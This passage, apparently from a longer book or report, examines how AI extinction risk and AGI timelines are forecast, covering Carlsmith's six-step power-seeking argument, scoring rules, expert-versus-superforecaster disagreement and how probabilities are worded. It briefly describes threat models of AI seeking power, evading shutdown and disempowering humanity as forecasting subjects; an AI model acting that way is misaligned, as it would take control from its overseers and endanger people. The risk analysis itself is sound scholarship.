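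The best reply is that somebody has to choose a comparison for every forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and describe AI's uniqueness as a matter of degree. They also largely agree with Scott Alexander that giving a probability to a one-off event is fine in principle, but they object that these particular probabilities are too poor for governments to use. Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, disagrees in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, and thinks probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy, partly because they let others keep track of who was right. Keeping track works for forecasts about AI's progress, but it doesn't help much with forecasts of extinction.

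With a good theory, scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an asteroid wiping out humanity. They have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often larger ones should happen. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests around the world. The closest equivalents for AI are models based on the brain, such as Cotra's, but these are much less reliable and estimate when AGI could arrive, not whether people could control it.

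This premise is correct, but it would rule out much of what governments already do. Nobody has a tested theory of how nuclear wars start, yet states spend heavily on preventing them. A partial theory can also be useful, because if a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, people can look for evidence about each one.

### Judgement that nobody can score

Forecasters have no frequencies or theory to work from, so they have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons that the tournament's forecasters gave and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. One reason was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. The forecasts also vary widely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* converts each forecast of extinction from AI into a yearly risk.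 The middle 90% of the nonzero forecasts range from about 1 in 80 million to about 1 in 170.

A good record on other questions would help only if the skill carried over. If someone with a superb record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, few people would start to expect aliens. Before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), written by some of its organisers, described forecasting tournaments as a poor fit for existential risk, partly because it is hard to find short-range questions that could stand in for the long-range ones.

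Narayanan and Kapoor's most original argument is that even an enormous record wouldn't expose someone who exaggerates small risks. Imagine two forecasters who answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One of them always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. If an event's true probability $p$ is below 1%, the second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by $(0.01 - p)^2$. Averaged over all questions, the difference is tiny:

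$$\int_0^{0.01}(0.01-p)^2\,dp = \frac{0.01^3}{3} \approx 0.0000003$$

Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that detecting this reliably would take about a trillion questions. Using the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would reduce that to about a hundred million.

But they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the noise comes from which questions each one happens to get. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the rare events, and about 80,000 questions would give the better forecaster a 95% chance of getting the better score. If every question were about an event with a probability below 1%, roughly 800 would be enough. Larger exaggerations are even easier to catch. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If 1% had been right, there would have been only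 a 5% chance of that.

We can identify forecasters who exaggerate small risks if we have hundreds of rare events to test them on. There aren't hundreds of possible AI catastrophes, and a forecaster who judges rare floods well may not judge AI well. The main obstacle is therefore the lack of past cases, and the argument about scoring adds less than the trillion figure makes it seem.

### Are the guesses too high?

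Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think the guesses are inflated. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Once a tournament publishes its medians, later forecasters may start from those numbers and adjust them slightly, so the estimates could converge without new evidence.

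They think scoring rules push in the same direction. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens, so a forecaster with only a vague range in mind has a reason to choose the upper end. This is not quite right, as they acknowledge in a footnote, because the average of the range has the best expected score. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should answer about 5%. That looks high to anyone thinking in factors of ten, but it isn't an exaggeration, since it is the overall chance of catastrophe given what this person believes.

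The selection effects are more convincing, although forecasts can also be too low. The tournament's superforecasters gave an average chance of less than 10% to four AI milestones that have since been reached. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasts might be too low. They say people use high estimates to argue for restrictions on AI, so the burden of proof falls on those who give such estimates. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone that they would probably increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor also claim.

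### Declining to give a number

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, argues in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that governments and individuals who ignore a forecast are still making a bet about the future.

It's sometimes possible to work out what the bet is. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and reduce the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and a government values avoiding that catastrophe at $100 trillion. If $p$ is the probability of the catastrophe without the rule, the rule is worth its cost when

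$$0.1 \times p \times \$100\text{ trillion} > \$10\text{ billion}$$

which means when $p$ is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule because it costs too much is acting as if the risk is lower than that, even if no official has ever written down a figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. That is good advice for measures that impose little burden and have other benefits, but it doesn't help with measures that are justified only if the risk is above 0.1%, or 1%, and those are the ones people argue about. The reader who objected that uncertainty can support either side also asked why policies shouldn't have to work well if the risk is high.

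Their more fundamental answer is that an implicit probability doesn't justify a policy. A company that must stop releasing its models openly deserves an explanation, and saying that every policy involves some bet doesn't give it one. This is a reasonable principle for a free society, but it favours leaving AI alone when the evidence is poor, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Someone who thinks people also have a right not to have companies gamble with their lives would put that burden on the developers.

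Another reader pointed out that even an accurate probability could mislead planners if it already includes the effect of efforts to reduce the risk. To plan for asteroids, a government needs to know the risk if nobody tries to deflect them. If the estimate assumes a successful deflection programme, the government might wrongly conclude that it doesn't need one. For AI, "doing nothing" is hard to define, because companies make their products more controllable as part of ordinary business. One person may estimate 2% assuming a large effort to make AI safe, while another estimates 10% assuming hardly any, so the two might not disagree.

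*Conditional forecasts*, which state what happens if some condition holds, can deal with much of this. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), a post for the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests asking how likely an outcome would be under each of two policies. A government could then compare the two answers, and the difference between them would need to be reliable even if the answers themselves are not.

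### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith divided the judgement into six steps to make it easier to examine, and estimated the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones had happened. His report is about AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), makes and carries out plans, and understands how gaining power over people would help it.

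| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build AI that won't seek power in unintended ways than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of this AI does seek power, and causes more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
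| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the third step 40%. He expects it to be very hard to build AI that would never seek power in any situation, but thinks it may be much easier to build AI that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. He also expects testing to reveal many problems unless the AI hides them. He gives the fifth step 40% as well. Damage of $1 trillion, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control, but a world that had already let things go that far would be in serious trouble.

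In May 2022, a little over a year after finishing the report, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Faster AI progress alone can't explain that increase within the six steps, because the product would rise only to 7.9% even if the first step were certain. He must have become more pessimistic about a later step or given more weight to other routes to catastrophe.

The total is very sensitive to the inputs. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for every step, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. The cause is simple arithmetic. If each of $n$ steps has probability $q$, the total is $q^n$:

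| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 34% | 12% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 53% | 35% |

Few people could say whether they mean 0.7 or 0.9 by "quite likely", but a six-step argument gives a 12% chance of catastrophe if each step has a probability of 0.7, and a 53% chance if each has a probability of 0.9.

In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reports filling in the six steps before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. Shah got a similar total of 3%, and later thought it should be closer to 4%. The similarity is weaker support for Carlsmith's estimate than it seems, because both totals omit anything the six steps leave out.

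In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates arrives at 1.6% and objects to averages on statistical grounds. Suppose the right value for each of six steps is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, independently of the others. The average value is 0.6, so the average total is $0.6^6$, or 4.7%. But the typical case has three low values and three high ones, which gives only 2.0%. A few combinations with many high values pull up the average. Bates concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. That can be true without making the average wrong. Decisions about how much to spend on safety should account for the chance that the risk is much higher, and the average does this.

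### Too many steps or too few paths

People can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, a common error that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Carlsmith discusses several ways this can happen. People are reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 95% or 99%, so every extra step lowers the total. They also find it hard to imagine how much their views would change if the earlier steps had happened.

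The second problem can be very large. Take the same six steps with values of 0.3 or 0.9, but suppose that one underlying fact, such as how hard AI is to control, makes all of them low or all of them high. Each step still has a 60% chance when considered separately. But the chance that all six happen is

$$\frac{0.3^6 + 0.9^6}{2} \approx 27\%$$

A forecaster who gives each of the six steps a 60% probability gets 4.7% for all six happening, which is nearly six times too low. The correct probabilities rise with each step (60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%) because each step that comes true is evidence that the world is of the dangerous kind.

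Carlsmith checked for this by reducing the argument to three steps, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These again multiply to about 5%. He doesn't consider this much of a test, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also warns against the opposite mistake. Some events do require many things to go wrong, and a single question about the conclusion can hide how many.

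Another criticism is that the six steps describe only one path to catastrophe. AI could seek power without having all three abilities Carlsmith lists, or someone could build dangerous AI out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. His total is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two for the missing cases. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it might be more natural to list the many ways that things could go wrong. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland suspects that Carlsmith's framing leads readers to estimates that are too low, because Carlsmith asks how humanity could run into a catastrophe rather than how it would reach a state where catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

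Framing can reverse the answer. If catastrophe requires six failures, each with a probability of 0.8, it has a 26% chance. If safety requires six successes, each with a probability of 0.8, safety has a 26% chance and catastrophe has 74%. Which list is right depends on whether the world would be safe if people did nothing special about AI. The two sides disagree about that, and multiplying the probabilities doesn't settle it.

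Carlsmith also has doubts that would lower his estimate. The story feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and most such stories about the future turn out to be wrong. Most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who were already worried. He tried to allow for both, but there is no formula for doing so.

The steps are more useful for finding a disagreement than for calculating a total. Shah could say that the main difference from Carlsmith was greater optimism about fixing problems as they appear. Comparing only the totals, 3% and 5%, wouldn't have shown that.

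### Two sides that couldn't persuade each other

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 worried and sceptical participants to try to find the source of a much bigger disagreement. The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project between people who disagree. The worried participants were experts, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Morris explains that the institute wanted a new format because the two camps in its 2022 tournament had often agreed about the near future while disagreeing about extinction, so waiting to check their near-term forecasts couldn't show who was right. In the new format, people have to show that they understand the other side's argument before they attack it.

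According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, neither side moved substantially towards the other, and their median estimates of the risk stayed far apart, at 20% and 0.12%. The questions they chose as most likely to change their minds included whether an outside evaluator would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But one of the best questions was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

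Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem, since people had weeks to clear it up. The two sides were closer about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics saw a real chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried side's was 40% for a broader set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being.

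If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 0.12% risk by 2100 would grow to only about 1.6% over 1,000 years. The sceptics must therefore expect most of the danger to come after 2100, or think the milder outcomes are much more likely than an existential catastrophe. To the extent that they simply expected AI to develop slowly, its rapid progress since 2023 is a reason to raise their estimates for this century. But the 1,000-year forecasts rest on even less evidence, so the agreement may show only that people are less confident about the very distant future.

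### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The public's estimates fell sharply when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead of percentages, possibly because most people, unlike the participants in that project, haven't thought hard about their numbers. When asked for percentages, 912 college graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

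A follow-up survey asked respondents from the same sample to answer in the form "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them ten examples of probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower and a third of the listed chance of a newborn becoming president.

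The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each mattered. Several of the examples were extremely unlikely events, which may have led people to give very low probabilities. Percentages may have the opposite effect, because people rarely use numbers below 1% in everyday life. Showing everyone the same examples, but using percentages for half the people and odds for the other half, would separate the two effects.

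Most respondents to public surveys probably didn't have a probability of extinction in mind before they answered. They may have felt that extinction was possible but unlikely, and "unlikely" is a few per cent on one response scale and one in several million on another. These surveys are therefore nearly useless as estimates of the risk, though they may show whether people are becoming more worried if the question stays the same.

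A much smaller effect on experts and superforecasters would still matter, because their median probabilities of extinction from AI differ by a factor of only about eight. If the format changed superforecasters' answers by a factor a thousand times smaller than it did the public's, their answers would still change by a factor of 600.

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people handle tiny probabilities badly. As Morris explains, they usually treat a very small chance as zero, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat a catastrophe forecast at 0.000001% as if the forecast were 0.001%, a thousand times higher.

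One reader objected that people probably overstate tiny risks more often than they understate them, because they seldom think about chances as small as 0.000001% and may answer 0.001% when they mean something far smaller. If so, the precautionary rule would exaggerate the risk further. Morris proposes testing forecasters on simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. Such tests could show whether the reader is right and identify people who can tell very small probabilities apart, but they wouldn't show whether those people understand AI.

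## How should forecasters state their confidence?

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists separate *probability*, which is how likely an outcome is, from *confidence*, which is how good the grounds for that probability are, because equal probabilities can rest on different evidence. As Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads with high confidence. Someone could also reasonably give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, but few people could honestly do so with high confidence.

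Two people who give the same probability can respond differently to new evidence. Suppose they estimate a coin's chance of landing heads with a standard rule, (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). One has seen 500 heads in 1,000 tosses and the other has seen one head in two tosses, so both estimate 50%. If the coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the first person's estimate rises to 50.5% and the second's to 86%.

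An AGI forecaster's estimate can change substantially within a few years. AI Futures Project lists Eli Lifland's past medians, at first for transformative AI and later for AGI. His median was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in November 2025. Each date may have been a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but a reader in 2021 also needed to know how easily the 2060 estimate could change.

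Low confidence in a forecast doesn't make the event improbable. If nobody can be confident that AGI will arrive by 2030, it doesn't follow that AGI probably won't arrive by then, because that forecast relies on the same poor evidence. Someone who distrusts a forecast should adjust it towards what they would have believed without it, which means lowering a forecast of 90% and raising a forecast of 1%.

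### Allowing for a wrong model

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this idea into a formula. They were interested in calculations of very small risks, such as the risk that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. A calculation like that gives the probability of the event only if the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability of the event itself, a forecaster also has to allow for the argument being wrong:

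$$P(X) = P(X \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(X \mid \text{unsound})\,P(\text{unsound})$$

Suppose a timeline model gives a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is sound. If the model is unsound, the forecaster would estimate 10% instead. The forecaster's overall probability is then 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%, or 25%.

The fallback is the hardest number to choose, because it is what the forecaster would believe without their best tool. If the fallback could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, the answer could be anywhere from 21% to 40%. The table gives the result for other values.

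| Chance that the model is sound | Fallback 2% | Fallback 10% | Fallback 40% | Fallback 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36% | 37% | 40% | 42% |
| 50% | 21% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 16% | 40% | 56% |

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Allowing for such flaws will almost always raise an estimate as low as one in a billion, but it could raise or lower an estimate of 40%.

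They think the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. That is true when an argument is almost certainly sound, as a physicist's might be. Structural uncertainty about AGI models is far greater, so the correction can be large at any probability.

A forecaster can estimate the chance that a model is sound by multiplying the chances that its background theory is good enough for the purpose, that the model applies the theory properly, and that the calculation is right. For AGI, the theory might be that skill at coding and AI research leads to general ability. If the theory has an 80% chance of being good enough, the model has a 70% chance of applying a good enough theory properly, and the calculation has a 90% chance of being right, the model has about a 50% chance of being sound.

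Even 90% confidence in the calculation may be too high. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real-world use. AGI forecasts have contained errors too, including the misread spreadsheet column in Armstrong and Sotala's study, METR's fitting mistake and the bug in the *AI 2027* timelines model. Most such errors move a date by months and don't ruin the forecast, but forecasters can't know in advance whether their own errors are more serious.

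A second argument for a forecast supports more confidence if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 50% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 25%. But if two AGI models both assume that software skill will turn into general ability, an error in that assumption could make both wrong, and the chance that both are flawed could stay close to 50%.

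Forecasters usually make this correction by feel and call the result an *all-things-considered probability*. The AI Futures Project reports that in August 2026, Brendan Halstead used its model and got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Someone would get roughly the same figures if they gave the model an 80% chance of being sound and thought the probabilities for the two dates were 20% and 40% if it wasn't. Someone else would get them with a 50% chance that the model is sound, and probabilities of 50% and 70% if it isn't. Only the second person thinks an Automated Coder will probably arrive by January 2035 even if the model is unsound. A reader can't tell from the final figures which of these views Halstead holds.

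Doubts about a model can push forecast dates earlier as well as later. In January 2026, Lifland put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model did. He put AGI about a year and a half earlier, because the model left out AI's help in designing chips and automating the wider economy. In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more certain than the model because the model's three methods gave similar dates. That is the least convincing of these adjustments, since the methods weren't independent.

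### One number or a range?

If a forecaster can't say whether the fallback probability is 2% or 40%, should they publish a single probability of 25% or a range of 21% to 40%? A range of probabilities differs from a range of dates. The forecast "an 80% chance that AGI arrives between 2028 and 2060" gives a 32-year range of dates but a single probability.

John Maynard Keynes wrote that for some questions, such as the price of copper twenty years ahead or when a new invention would become obsolete, there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the reply that every event is unique in some way, so this objection would rule out far too much. Planners now speak of *deep uncertainty* when people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities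 to put into it. AGI seems to qualify, since Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about it.

The philosopher Adam Elga gives an example of why someone might prefer a range to a single probability. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is it that the next object is toothpaste? Answers of 18%, 54% and 91% all seem silly, and a cleverer person with a better computer wouldn't do any better, because the evidence doesn't support any particular number. Giving a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest.

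But Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational people would never have such ranges. Suppose somebody tells you in advance that they will offer you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other.

| | If it rains | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

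Refusing both bets is a mistake, because taking both guarantees $5. Anyone with an exact probability avoids this mistake, since Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60% and Bet B if it's above 40%. Someone whose range runs from 10% to 80% can't say whether either bet is good or bad, so they seem free to refuse the first and then the second.

Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem. The person could act on the midpoint, 45%, but then the range wouldn't affect anything they do. They could narrow their range to 60–80% after refusing Bet A, but refusing a bet isn't evidence about the weather. Or they could treat the two refusals as irrational together even though each is rational alone. Elga objects that Bet B pays the same whether or not anyone offered Bet A, so the earlier offer shouldn't matter.

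Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people who use ranges of probabilities can make a reasonable series of decisions. For example, someone who knows that both bets are coming could compare the possible combinations first and stick to a plan. Elga thinks that having made a plan is no reason to follow it unless abandoning it has a downside, but abandoning a plan usually does have a downside for governments and companies.

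Even if Elga is right, a reader needs more than one number from a forecaster. Elga allows that two people with the same evidence might reasonably hold different exact probabilities, so a reader can't tell from a forecast of 25% whether an equally sensible person would have said 5% or 60%.

The ends of a range can be as arbitrary as a single number, and a Brier score needs one probability, not two. Ranges can also change in odd ways with new evidence. In the usual theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains, a person holds a set of probabilities and updates each one separately. Suppose the set runs from 5% to 50% for AGI by 2030, and then news arrives that is four times as likely if AGI is coming by then as it is otherwise. The range becomes 17% to 80%, which is wider than before. A range of 0.1% to 99.9% would become 0.4% to 99.97%, so a forecaster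 who tries to be humble by starting with a very wide range can learn almost nothing from the news.

Friedman and colleagues tested whether exact numbers contain real information. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, rounded them to coarser scales, and measured how much worse the average Brier score became.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
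|---|---|---|
| The seven levels of the current US intelligence scale | 0.7% worse | 6% worse |
| Seven equal steps | 1.9% worse | 40% worse |
| Three steps (low, medium or high) | 12% worse | 236% worse |
| Two steps (likely or not) | 31% worse | 562% worse |

Exact numbers clearly helped the superforecasters, but mostly near 0% and 100%. Suppose the probability scale is divided into three equal ranges and each forecast is rounded to the middle of its range. If an event has a true probability of 1%, a forecast of 1% becomes about 17%, and the expected Brier score becomes 248% worse. If the true probability is 25%, the same rounding makes the score only about 4% worse. For a question like AGI by 2030, where sensible forecasts are often between 20% and 60%, the difference between 25% and 28% matters little. Precision would matter much more for extinction risk, where forecasts are tiny, but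 nobody has shown that forecasters have the skill to provide it.

Precision can make forecasts less accurate when forecasters lack skill. When the researchers looked only at forecasts below 14% or above 86%, rounding made the whole group slightly more accurate on the median question, perhaps because many forecasters had been overconfident. The forecasters also made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, so the results are weak evidence about predictions for 2040. The study compared numbers with vague words by replacing each word with the midpoint of its range. It's good evidence against saying "likely" when you mean 70%, but it doesn't show that 70% is better than "60% to 80%".

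Forecasters can satisfy most people on both sides by giving one number and explaining what would change it. "About 25%, but between 21% and 40% depending on what is true if the model is wrong" gives Elga a number to bet with and shows everyone else where the doubt is. About three-quarters of the forecasts in the study were multiples of 5%, which seems a sensible limit on precision for AGI forecasts too. Planners who can't agree on a number can use methods that don't need one, but they still benefit from knowing which assumption they disagree about.

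### Words for probability and words for confidence

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. They advised President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote this meant "not too good", as Friedman and colleagues recount, but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. He approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed.

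US intelligence agencies have since tried to fix the meanings of such words with a standard called Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, has tried to do the same with its own scale.

| ICD 203 | Probability | IPCC | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
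| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The two scales define several of the same words differently. A 60% chance of AGI by 2035 is "likely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. A 30% chance of AGI by 2030 is "unlikely" on both scales. That word is correct, but many readers would stop worrying when they saw it, and might not if they saw "30%" instead.

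The IPCC also has a separate scale for confidence, which runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree. A forecast date for AGI would rate poorly on both. The panel usually gives a probability only when its confidence is high, so under the same practice an AGI date might get "low confidence" and no probability. That suits a panel with many well-supported findings to report, but a government asking about AGI would learn only that experts are unsure, not whether their best guess at the probability is 5% or 50%.

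ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, in case readers confuse the two. Analysts' statements can still be unclear. In January 2017, American agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election, with the official scale of probability words attached. Friedman and colleagues point out that its key judgements didn't use any of those words. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers can't tell from the wording whether the National Security Agency thought this was less likely or thought the evidence was weaker.

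Defining the words doesn't solve the problem either, because people keep their own definitions. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the words meant. The readers' answers were too close to 50%. For example, they took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%. Giving them the official table of definitions didn't fix this. Printing the numbers next to the words in each sentence worked better.

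AGI forecasters should describe their evidence instead of grading it, which takes only a few more words. "Low confidence" could mean that there is little data, that experts disagree, or that the estimate is likely to change next month.

### How a most likely year became a prediction

Even forecasters who use numbers can mislead people if they don't explain which statistic they are giving. For example, many readers of *AI 2027* thought its authors expected AGI to probably arrive by the year in the title. That year was close to their *mode*, the single most likely year, and their medians were later.

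The invented forecast below shows how the two can come apart.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9% | 9% |
| 2027 | 16% | 25% |
| 2028 | 12% | 37% |
| 2029 | 8% | 45% |
| 2030 | 5% | 50% |
| Later or never | 50% | – |

This forecaster's mode is 2027 and median is the end of 2030. The forecaster can truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive and that there is a 75% chance it won't have arrived by the end of that year. AGI forecasts often have this lopsided shape because AGI can't arrive in the past but could be many decades away. AI Futures Project also expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the remaining probability over a longer period.

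The authors didn't plan the confusion. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explains that 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median when they started writing in early 2024. By publication in April 2025 his median was a year later, but moving the whole story would have taken a lot of work. The introduction to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) calls the scenario their "best guess". They put the later median in a footnote, and added a plain note about modes and medians to the main text on 22 November 2025.

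After the authors released the AI Futures Model, with its later dates, at the end of December 2025, *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. *Inc.* announced that the expert, Daniel Kokotajlo, had predicted the end of humanity in 2027. He hadn't, and in *AI 2027* humanity is destroyed in only one of the two endings, in 2030. AI Futures Project also found that several newspapers had attributed a date to Kokotajlo that its website had calculated from Lifland's inputs. These were the journalists' mistakes, but the authors had made them easy to make by putting a year in the title, which reaches far more people than a footnote does.

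Scenario writers face a similar problem with every event in the story. Lifland gives the example of something "super crazy" that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step will leave it out every time. Yet the chance of at least one such event in two years is

$$1 - 0.97^{24} \approx 52\%$$

A story made entirely of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole, and it can have too few surprises. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have included more. However, any particular surprise is improbable and easy for critics to attack. He recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the AI has in the story. Readers can use a scenario like this to think through one possible future in detail, but they need a separate table of probabilities to know what its authors expect.

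### Two forecasts rewritten

"AGI will arrive by 2030" is overconfident. It gives no probability and no definition, and it would be hard to score even in 2031. Here is a better version, using the invented figures from earlier in this section and the definition of AGI from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel:

> There is about a 25% chance that, by the end of 2030, AI will be on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 at 90% or more of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The chance is 10% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2040. These figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. A model based on time horizons gives 40% for 2030, but it has only an even chance of being sound, so the 25% is the average of that 40% and the 10% estimated without the model.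 Replacing the 10% with other reasonable estimates would give a final answer between 21% and 40%. The chance for 2030 will rise to 40% if AI can complete month-long software projects 80% of the time by the end of 2027, and fall to 15% if it can't.

The last two sentences make the forecast much easier to check. Today's probability has to equal the weighted average of the possible later ones, so this forecaster must give AI a 40% chance of reaching month-long projects in time (0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 15% = 25%). That question resolves three years before the main one, so if the forecaster is badly wrong about several questions like it, readers will have reason to distrust the 25% before 2030.

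Stating the condition also lets readers adjust the forecast for their own views about politics. Someone who expects a deliberate slowdown with 30% probability, and thinks AGI would then have only a 5% chance of arriving by 2030, should lower the 25% forecast to 19%. Forecasters often forget to state such conditions. Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project hadn't settled whether its dates allowed for a slowdown. The project admits that its supplementary material implied they did, while some authors assumed they didn't.

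The other kind of bad forecast is empty: "AI could transform the economy in the coming decades, although much remains uncertain." Nothing that happens could prove it wrong. Such forecasts are common. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* notes that most published forecasts describe events imprecisely and use vague words for how certain they are. A useful version could take its figures from the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed:

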